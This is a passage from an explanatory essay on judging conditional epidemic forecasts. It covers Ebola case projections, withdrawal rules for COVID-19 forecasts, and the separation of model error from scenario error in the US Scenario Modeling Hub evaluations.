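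Mwenebitu and colleagues fitted the Gompertz curve to earlier data four times, and each time it underestimated the 14 July total, by 6 to 27 per cent. A more flexible curve fitted the data better and implied a final total of more than 24,000 cases. They therefore called their results "highly uncertain planning scenarios" and warned against treating them as upper limits.

Assuming that daily cases would stay constant from late August would have worked much better. If the DRC had continued to confirm 85 cases a day, its average for the three weeks to 23 August, it would have had about 12,900 by 17 November, 11 per cent more than it did. This cumulative comparison understates the error, because nearly half of those cases had already been confirmed by 23 August. For new cases alone, the projection would have been 21 per cent too high. That is still good for a 12-week projection, but nobody could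 have known in August that growth in some provinces would keep offsetting decline in others.

### Whether a warning can make itself false

CDC called its 2014 estimates "a warning and a call to action", and Funk and colleagues report that people later credited the 1.4 million figure with triggering the international response. If so, the projection helped prevent the epidemic it described. As with IHME's projection of 60,000 deaths, an outcome under different conditions doesn't show that the projection was wrong. But anyone whose alarming projection fails can say that people acted on it, so that claim needs separate evidence.

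| Evidence | If the warning worked | If the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions on money and staff | Officials changed their plans after seeing the projection | They had already decided |
| When transmission slowed | After the extra measures began | Before they could have had an effect |
| Where it slowed | Mostly where the measures arrived | Just as much elsewhere |
| Model rerun with the real measures | Close to the actual number of cases | Still much too high |

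Both explanations can be partly true. A response may save many lives even if the model overestimated how bad the epidemic would have been without it. The response may also have worked without being influenced by the projection.

It is unclear whether the projections influenced decisions in 2014. CDC's report appeared on 26 September and said the US government and international organisations had recently announced commitments, so the published figure did not prompt them. But *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, a later CDC review of projects that began in August 2014, says the agency's modellers were first asked to compare cases with and without interventions. Officials may therefore have seen similar estimates before publication.

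The timing suggests that much of the slowdown had other causes. By the end of October, *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak* (Shaman, Yang and Kandula, 2014) had reported some evidence of slowing growth in Liberia. Five weeks is very little time to build and staff treatment units. In Sierra Leone, extra beds arrived in December, according to *Temporal Changes in Ebola Transmission in Sierra Leone* (Camacho, Kucharski and colleagues, 2015). By then R in Western Area had already fallen from a median estimate of 2.9 in mid-August to 0.9, although the August estimate was very uncertain (90 per cent interval 1.2 to 6.9).

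CDC attributed the improvement to treatment units, home care kits, safe burials, education and changes in behaviour. Families who had seen neighbours die after washing a body would probably have become more careful without CDC's projection. *Ebola cases and health system demand in Liberia*, which modelled the same epidemic, allowed hospital admission and safe burial to change over time and contrasted this with CDC's approach. A model without such changes can't show how much of the slowdown would have happened anyway.

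CDC's own scenario with interventions is the closest thing to a rerun. The blog emptywheel puts its total at 25,000 to 30,000 actual cases by 20 January 2015. This is far closer to the outcome than 1.4 million, but it supports the model only weakly, because CDC chose the isolation levels in advance instead of using the levels that were actually reached.

The response probably prevented many cases, and the published figure may have added to political support for it. Even without the response, growth probably would not have continued at August's rate until January. Treating the figure as a forecast also did lasting harm. When CDC published its 2026 scenarios, Newsday noted that some of the agency's 2014 modelling had "proved to be way off".

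The claim is weaker for 2026. CDC said it wanted to help marshal resources, but on the day the scenarios appeared, WHO and the African Union's health agency said they needed $518 million for the response, Modern Ghana reported, so they can't have been reacting to the publication. The response grew, but six months into the outbreak most deaths still happened outside treatment centres. A large rise in isolation prompted by the warning therefore probably doesn't explain the gap between 5,514 confirmed cases and 20,000.

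Three kinds of data could show the reason. An antibody survey would give a better estimate of how many people were infected. Records of when patients fell ill and when they entered isolation would replace CDC's assumed percentages with measured ones. Comparing health zones where treatment centres opened early with similar zones where fighting kept health workers out would show how much isolation reduced transmission. If CDC's model still gave 20,000 cases by 22 August with the measured isolation levels, and the antibody survey indicated only 8,000, then the model was wrong regardless of the warning's effect.

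## Checking the assumptions and scoring the forecast

A forecaster can start checking a conditional forecast the week after publishing it. Hospital admissions show whether the prediction has been accurate so far. The contact survey, the laboratory's variant counts and the weather record show whether the assumptions still hold. Both checks are necessary because a forecast can remain accurate after an assumption has failed, as Warwick's March 2021 projection did, or be wrong even though every assumption holds.

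### Withdrawal rules

Forecasters seldom decide in advance what would make them withdraw a forecast. In September 2021 the organisers of the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub stopped publishing combined case forecasts beyond one week and hospital forecasts beyond 14 days. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021), who include the Hub's leaders, say they had set no criteria beforehand. After reviewing past performance, they settled on an informal rule that coverage of the 95 per cent intervals should not stay below 50 per cent for more than three weeks in a row. Nearly all the forecasts they suspended had failed this test.

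A single bad week doesn't trigger the rule, which is sensible, but the rule is slow. If four-week forecasts start to fail, the fourth failure in a row is known only seven weeks after the first bad forecast was made, and by then the wave may have peaked. Reich and colleagues also warn that forecasts three or four weeks ahead can look accurate for months before a run of failures. They would want good forecasts of both the rise and the fall of another wave before publishing forecasts at the longer horizons again.

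Checking the assumptions can be faster than scoring the forecast. When Omicron appeared, the Scenario Modeling Hub cancelled its tenth round of projections before release, and MIDAS Network's *COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub Round 11 Announcement* invited teams to a new round about the variant. In England, SPI-M-O's *Medium-term projections, 8 December 2021* (2021) still extended the trend in data up to 6 December, with a notice that the projections could not yet reflect Omicron's rapid increase. Because hospital admissions lag infections, extending the trend was reasonable for about the first ten days. After that, the modellers had good reason to doubt the projections, and ending the charts at that point would have been clearer than adding a notice.

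Forecasters can also automate the check on the trend itself. Jombart, Ghozzi and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time monitoring of COVID-19 dynamics using automated trend fitting and anomaly detection*, describe this method:

1. Set aside the latest k days and fit several simple models to the weeks before them.
2. Keep the best model and extend it over the k days, with a 95 per cent prediction interval.
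3. Flag every day on which the count falls outside the interval.

They advise making k longer than the usual delay in detecting a change but no longer than the period over which forecasts are reliable, typically three weeks at most. Even if the trend continues, about one day's count in 20 will fall outside the prediction interval by chance. With k at seven, and if the days are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 30 per cent and the chance of two or more is 4 per cent, so it is better to act on two flags than on one. The method can detect a break in the trend but can't identify its cause. In a retrospective test on calls and online reports to England's health service, it would have detected the outbreaks in Leicester and Blackburn two to three weeks before their local lockdowns in 2020.

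### Four weeks of checks in the region

Before publishing the October forecast, the region's epidemiologist could agree these rules with the hospitals:

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| One weekly survey above 8.6 contacts | Publish a projection with higher contacts beside the forecast |
| Two surveys in a row above 8.6 contacts | Replace the forecast |
| New variants above 10% of samples, or a weekly mean temperature below 10 °C | Replace the forecast |
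| Admissions outside the 80% interval two weeks in a row while every assumption holds | Withdraw the forecast and look for a fault in the model |

The first action is mild because one survey may be wrong. The last rule requires misses in two consecutive weeks because even a correct 80 per cent interval misses one week in five. Two misses in a row suggest a problem but don't prove it, since a chance rise in infections in one week carries over into the next.

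Suppose the four weeks go as follows, with new variants staying below 3 per cent throughout. The rerun column comes from the same model, with only the contact rate changed to the values the survey found.

| Week starting | Contacts | Temperature | Forecast admissions (upper limit) | Rerun | Actual admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October | 9.6 | 12.6 °C | 840 (900) | 840 | 840 |
| 12 October | 8.9 | 11.9 °C | 700 (780) | 900 | 920 |
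| 19 October | 8.8 | 11.1 °C | 580 (710) | 880 | 940 |
| 26 October | 8.7 | 10.4 °C | 490 (650) | 840 | 970 |

By the end of the second week, the epidemiologist has the first survey and can publish the projection that assumes higher contact rates. When the second survey arrives a week later, the epidemiologist replaces the forecast. Admissions have also been above the forecast interval for two weeks by then, but the failed assumption about contacts is an obvious explanation, so there is no reason yet to abandon the model.

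In the rerun, the extra contacts account for 350 of the 480 admissions above the forecast in the fourth week. The remaining gap grew from 2 per cent in the second week to about 15 per cent in the fourth. An autumn rise in transmission of the size considered earlier, with *a* = 0.2, would produce almost the same pattern. The check on season passed because the temperature never fell below 10 °C, but season was probably raising admissions anyway. The epidemiologist should replace the temperature limit with an explicit seasonal effect.

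In late December 2021, the growth of Omicron cases in England seemed to slow. SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on COVID-19, 22 December 2021* (2021) listed eight possible reasons, including caution before Christmas, fewer people seeking tests, uncounted reinfections and booster vaccinations, and called them "not possible to disentangle". The committee had low confidence that growth had slowed at all. The cause mattered because some of these changes could reverse after Christmas. Growth in the share of tests coming back positive showed no sign of slowing, which fits with people avoiding tests. A forecaster can tell such explanations apart only by measuring each one separately.

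### Rerunning the model with what happened

A rerun is a fair test only if the modellers change the inputs and nothing else. By then they know the outcome, and it is tempting to correct other things too. Howerton and Lessler suggest preparing a simple substitute in advance that gives the model's projection for any value of the uncertain condition. For the region, the epidemiologist could print one small table with the forecast:

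| Average contacts per day | Admissions in the fourth week |
|---|---|
| 7 | 280 |
| 8 | 490 |
| 9 | 800 |
| 10 | 1,250 |

Anyone with the survey results could then look up roughly what the model would have predicted.

*The need for methodological pluralism in epidemiological modelling* argues that before England reopened in July 2021, SAGE should have tested its models by putting measured changes in people's movement into forecasts for earlier periods. According to the paper, SAGE never did. The test would have been useful, although movement was a poor guide to contacts by the time of the reopening.

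Refitting a model to the outcome is a weaker test than rerunning it, because a refitted model has been adjusted to match the epidemic. *Modeling for COVID-19 college reopening decisions* describes how modellers at Cornell University calibrated their model to what had happened and used it to judge their plans for the 2020–21 academic year. They also compared actual infections with their original scenarios, which is better evidence. Infections stayed close to the central scenario and well below the pessimistic one for almost the whole autumn term.

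### Why an ordinary score misleads

The region's forecast, with an 80 per cent interval of 400 to 650, has a weighted interval score of 390 for the fourth week. A forecast that admissions would stay at 1,000 would have scored better, at 30. Most of the error came from contacts that the region's forecast had explicitly assumed would not happen, but anyone comparing only the two scores would conclude that the epidemiologist's model was useless.

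Howerton and Lessler write such an error as the sum of model miscalibration and scenario deviation:

forecast − actual outcome = (forecast − outcome if the assumptions had held) + (outcome if the assumptions had held − actual outcome).

Nobody can observe the outcome if the assumptions had held. In the region, the rerun was about 15 per cent too low. If the model would have been too low by the same percentage with contacts at 8, there would have been about 570 admissions. The equation is then

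490 − 970 = (490 − 570) + (570 − 970), or −480 = −80 − 400.

The forecast scores 43 when measured against 570, and the outcome is inside its interval. The claim that admissions would roughly halve if contacts stayed level was fairly good.

The rerun alone split the error differently, with 130 due to the model and 350 due to contacts, because it measures the model's error at about 9 contacts a day, while the forecast assumed about 8. Two models can have the same error under the conditions that occurred but very different errors under the conditions they assumed.

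Suppose instead that admissions would have been 290 with contacts at 8, and the rise in contacts brought them to 490. The forecast of 490 would look perfect because the two parts of the error, each 200 in size, would cancel. Howerton and Lessler therefore recommend also reporting the total error, which adds the sizes of the two parts and would be 400 here.

A test in 72 places shows how often each kind of failure occurs. In the summer of 2020, modellers projected COVID-19 cases for September and October to help choose sites for a vaccine trial. For each place, they ran five scenarios in which restrictions stayed the same or changed slightly, and took the range from the lowest median to the highest. *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions reduce the accuracy* (Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues, 2023) compares these ranges with reported cases.

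| | Cases inside the range | Cases outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Policy assumption right | 25 places | 26 places |
| Policy assumption wrong | 2 places | 19 places |

When the policy assumption was wrong, the projection nearly always failed. Houdroge and colleagues emphasise this result and conclude that modellers should revise projections when policies change. But the projections also failed in about half of the places where the assumption was right, and these failures were more than half of the total. They tested the assumption leniently, counting a policy change as right if it came within a month of the modelled date. The projected ranges were also too narrow because they left out the uncertainty within each scenario. In Paris, for example, the model projected that testing would detect infections in 0.41 to 0.52 per cent of people over 30 days, but the actual figure was 3.70 per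 cent.

### The evaluation of the US Scenario Modeling Hub

The largest attempt to separate the two kinds of error is *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (2023). It covers the 14 rounds the Hub released between February 2021 and November 2022. In each round, four to nine teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths for 12 to 52 weeks, usually under four scenarios in a 2 by 2 design.

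The researchers first checked whether each pair of assumptions had bracketed the true value. Of the 19 pairs they could check, 14 had. All five failures concerned vaccination coverage, where misses are easy to detect because health agencies keep an exact count. Misses are harder to detect for a variant's transmissibility, because published estimates vary so much that a pair of assumptions can bracket most of them fairly easily.

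Unanticipated variants were a bigger problem, invalidating the scenarios in 7 of the 14 rounds, and Omicron also led to the cancellation of the tenth. According to the evaluation, these variants arrived 22 weeks into the projections on average, with a median of 16. But five of the seven affected rounds were usable for only 13 to 22 weeks, so the average of 22 probably also counts rounds that no variant interrupted. A planner should expect closer to 13 to 16 usable weeks. The Hub also took an average of five weeks to release projections after defining the scenarios, which left less time before the next variant.

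To judge the models, the researchers selected what they call plausible scenario-weeks, in which the scenario was close enough to reality for a fair comparison:

1. Remove every week after an unanticipated variant passed 50 per cent of infections nationally. This removed 79 of 400 projection weeks.
2. In the remaining weeks, keep the scenario whose assumptions about vaccination and variants were closest to the later data. If actual coverage was 74 per cent, for example, a scenario with 70 per cent would stay and one with 80 per cent would go.
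3. If the data cannot separate two scenarios, keep both and give them equal weight.

This left 292 weeks, 173 of which had two plausible scenarios. The table shows how the projections did in the selected weeks. The last two rows show the ensemble's weighted interval score divided by another forecast's, so a value below 1 means the ensemble did better.

| | Cases | Admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
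| Coverage of the ensemble's 95% intervals | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Median coverage of single models' 95% intervals | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Score relative to no change | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Score relative to four-week forecasts | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

The individual models' intervals were much too narrow. Combining the models nearly doubled coverage, because the Hub's method kept most of the differences between their projections instead of averaging them away. But even in weeks selected because the scenarios were roughly right, about one in five outcomes fell outside the combined 95% interval.

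The scenario ensemble clearly outperformed the assumption of no change, but it did worse than the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts. The second comparison puts the scenarios at a disadvantage, because the forecasters updated their predictions every week and the scenario teams made theirs once, months ahead. The ensemble and the four-week forecasts each correctly predicted whether numbers would rise, stay flat or fall 43 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for extending the current trend. The ensemble correctly predicted only 24 per cent of the increases, which are the weeks that matter most to hospitals.

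Performance varied greatly between rounds and was worst in the Delta rounds. The two Omicron rounds of the following winter beat the four-week forecasts for cases and admissions, probably because early data from South Africa had informed the assumptions and behaviour was fairly stable. The thirteenth round did poorly although its assumptions about waning immunity agreed with later studies. Some models were very sensitive to exactly how immunity waned over time, which the scenarios had not specified.

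Behaviour was the least checked driver. The researchers had no data to test the assumptions about distancing and masks in three rounds, so they treated both levels of restrictions as equally plausible. If Americans relaxed faster than either level assumed, the resulting error would count against the models. The researchers identify changing behaviour as a likely cause of the models' error on Delta. They also could not test immune escape in the last four rounds but treated those rounds as valid throughout, so these rounds could not fail the check.

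### Choosing the closest scenario afterwards

The Hub published projections for four scenarios, and the researchers scored the one that turned out closest to reality, whereas a forecaster gets only one attempt. They acknowledge that this may "tip the scales" in favour of scenarios. Removing the weeks after a new variant also helped the projections, with scores as good or better in 64 of 84 comparisons, partly because the remaining weeks were less far ahead.

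The researchers chose scenarios by how realistic their assumptions were, not by their scores, so the method is stricter than it may sound. The plausible weeks had the best scores in only 24 of 42 combinations of round and outcome. In the other 18, a scenario further from reality or the weeks after a new variant scored better, which suggests that errors cancelled each other out.

The objection holds for planning but not for judging how well the models turn assumptions into projected admissions, which requires setting aside scenarios that did not happen. A hospital manager in July 2021 did not know which scenario would be closest, so the scores in the table overstate how useful the projections were for planning.

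### Estimating errors in scenarios that did not happen

Howerton and Lessler both worked on the Hub's evaluation but now advise against the method it used in most cases. They compare that method with two alternatives that use differences between places. Suppose 50 states had scenarios with 30 and 50 per cent vaccination coverage, and their actual coverage varied between those values. States with coverage near 30 per cent would then help to show what would have happened in the other states at 30 per cent.

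| Method | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Score only the closest scenario | A scenario close to reality, and a definition of "close" | Some scenario deviation remains in the score, and the other scenarios get no score |
| Estimate the model's error at each assumed value | Many places with different actual values, and an honest rerun of the model for each | Errors may be hard to fit, and separate fits can imply different outcomes for the same unrealised scenario |
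| Estimate what would have happened at each assumed value | Many places with different actual values, and data on other local causes | A statistical fit can miss effects such as susceptible depletion, and weekly numbers are harder to estimate than totals |

The methods were tested on simulated epidemics in 50 places, where the true outcome under every scenario was known. Scoring the closest scenario gave biased estimates of a model's error, and the bias was larger where actual coverage was further from the assumed value. The other two methods were about equally good at estimating a model's average error. The method that estimates errors directly matched their full distribution in 14 of 20 combinations of model and scenario, and the method that estimates outcomes matched it in 10. A match means only that a statistical test found no significant difference between the estimated and true distributions.

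Howerton and Lessler still prefer estimating outcomes when a good statistical model is available, because this approach can draw on established methods for inferring causes. A mistake in the estimated outcome also affects every model equally, so it doesn't change which model looks better. In the simulation, the approach worked well only when the researchers supplied each place's true R₀, which nobody would know exactly in practice. Perfect data, models with nearly the right structure, and a single number to predict for each place also made the test easier.

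Both alternatives would suit the Hub's assumptions about vaccination, since coverage differed between states. They would help less with a new variant, because the dates when it becomes dominant in most states fall within a few weeks of each other, and they would not help with unmeasured behaviour. A single region with one forecast has no other places to compare, so a rerun is probably the best available test.

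Modellers also have to decide how to treat assumptions that are the same in every scenario. Most teams in the Delta round assumed that immunity would not wane. The models may look better, and the scenario worse, if that assumption counts as part of the scenario rather than part of the model. Howerton and Lessler recommend writing the evaluation plan when designing the scenarios, so that nobody can make this choice afterwards to improve a score.

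### Combining the scenarios into one forecast

Another way to avoid choosing a scenario afterwards is to merge all four beforehand and score the result as an ordinary forecast. Bay, St-Onge and colleagues (2024) did this for ten of the Hub's rounds in *Ensemble2*. They started with the Hub's combined forecast for each scenario, then took the median of the four forecasts at each percentile. If the four upper limits for weekly admissions were 1,000, 1,200, 1,900 and 2,400, the combined upper limit would be 1,550, halfway between the middle two.

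In the second Omicron round, the combined 95 per cent intervals contained 94 per cent of outcomes. Coverage was also generally good in the other rounds, except the two about Delta. The combined forecast was always more accurate than the worst of the four scenarios, and its error typically ranged from 2 per cent smaller to 25 per cent larger than that of the best scenario. This is a good result, since the combined forecast can be made without knowing which scenario will come closest.

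For deaths, the method's error was 6 to 13 per cent below that of a no-change forecast updated every week, but 36 to 42 per cent above that of the Forecast Hub's four-week ensemble. Bay and colleagues describe the performance as comparable or superior to both, which seems too generous for deaths. They also removed the weeks after unanticipated variants took over, so they still chose which weeks to score, even though their method avoids choosing a scenario afterwards.

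Taking the median makes sense when the scenarios bracket a value that could fall anywhere between them, such as vaccination coverage. It can be badly misleading when the scenarios represent two distinct possibilities. Suppose the region's contacts will either stay at 8, with 400 to 650 admissions in the fourth week, or jump to 10, with 1,020 to 1,660. The median of two values is their average, so the combined interval is 710 to 1,155, which excludes both central projections, 490 and 1,250. Weighting the scenarios by probability, as in the earlier example, keeps both possibilities inside the range. Bay and colleagues also advise leaving out scenarios that exist only to compare policies and that nobody expects to happen.

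Forecasters can also update the combination as data arrive. Sherratt and colleagues collected 5,920 simulated epidemic curves from five models and four scenarios for Belgium, the Netherlands and Spain. They ignored which scenario each curve came from and gave more weight to the curves closest to the cases or deaths reported so far. This made little difference overall, with a median score of 0.99 relative to equal weights, where lower is better. With all 31 weeks of data the score improved to 0.77, but with only a few weeks it was similar or worse. For cases in Spain, reweighting made the forecasts worse until there were more than nine weeks of data. A curve can match the first few weeks by chance, so early agreement is a weak reason to prefer one scenario. Checking a scenario's assumptions directly is probably more informative.
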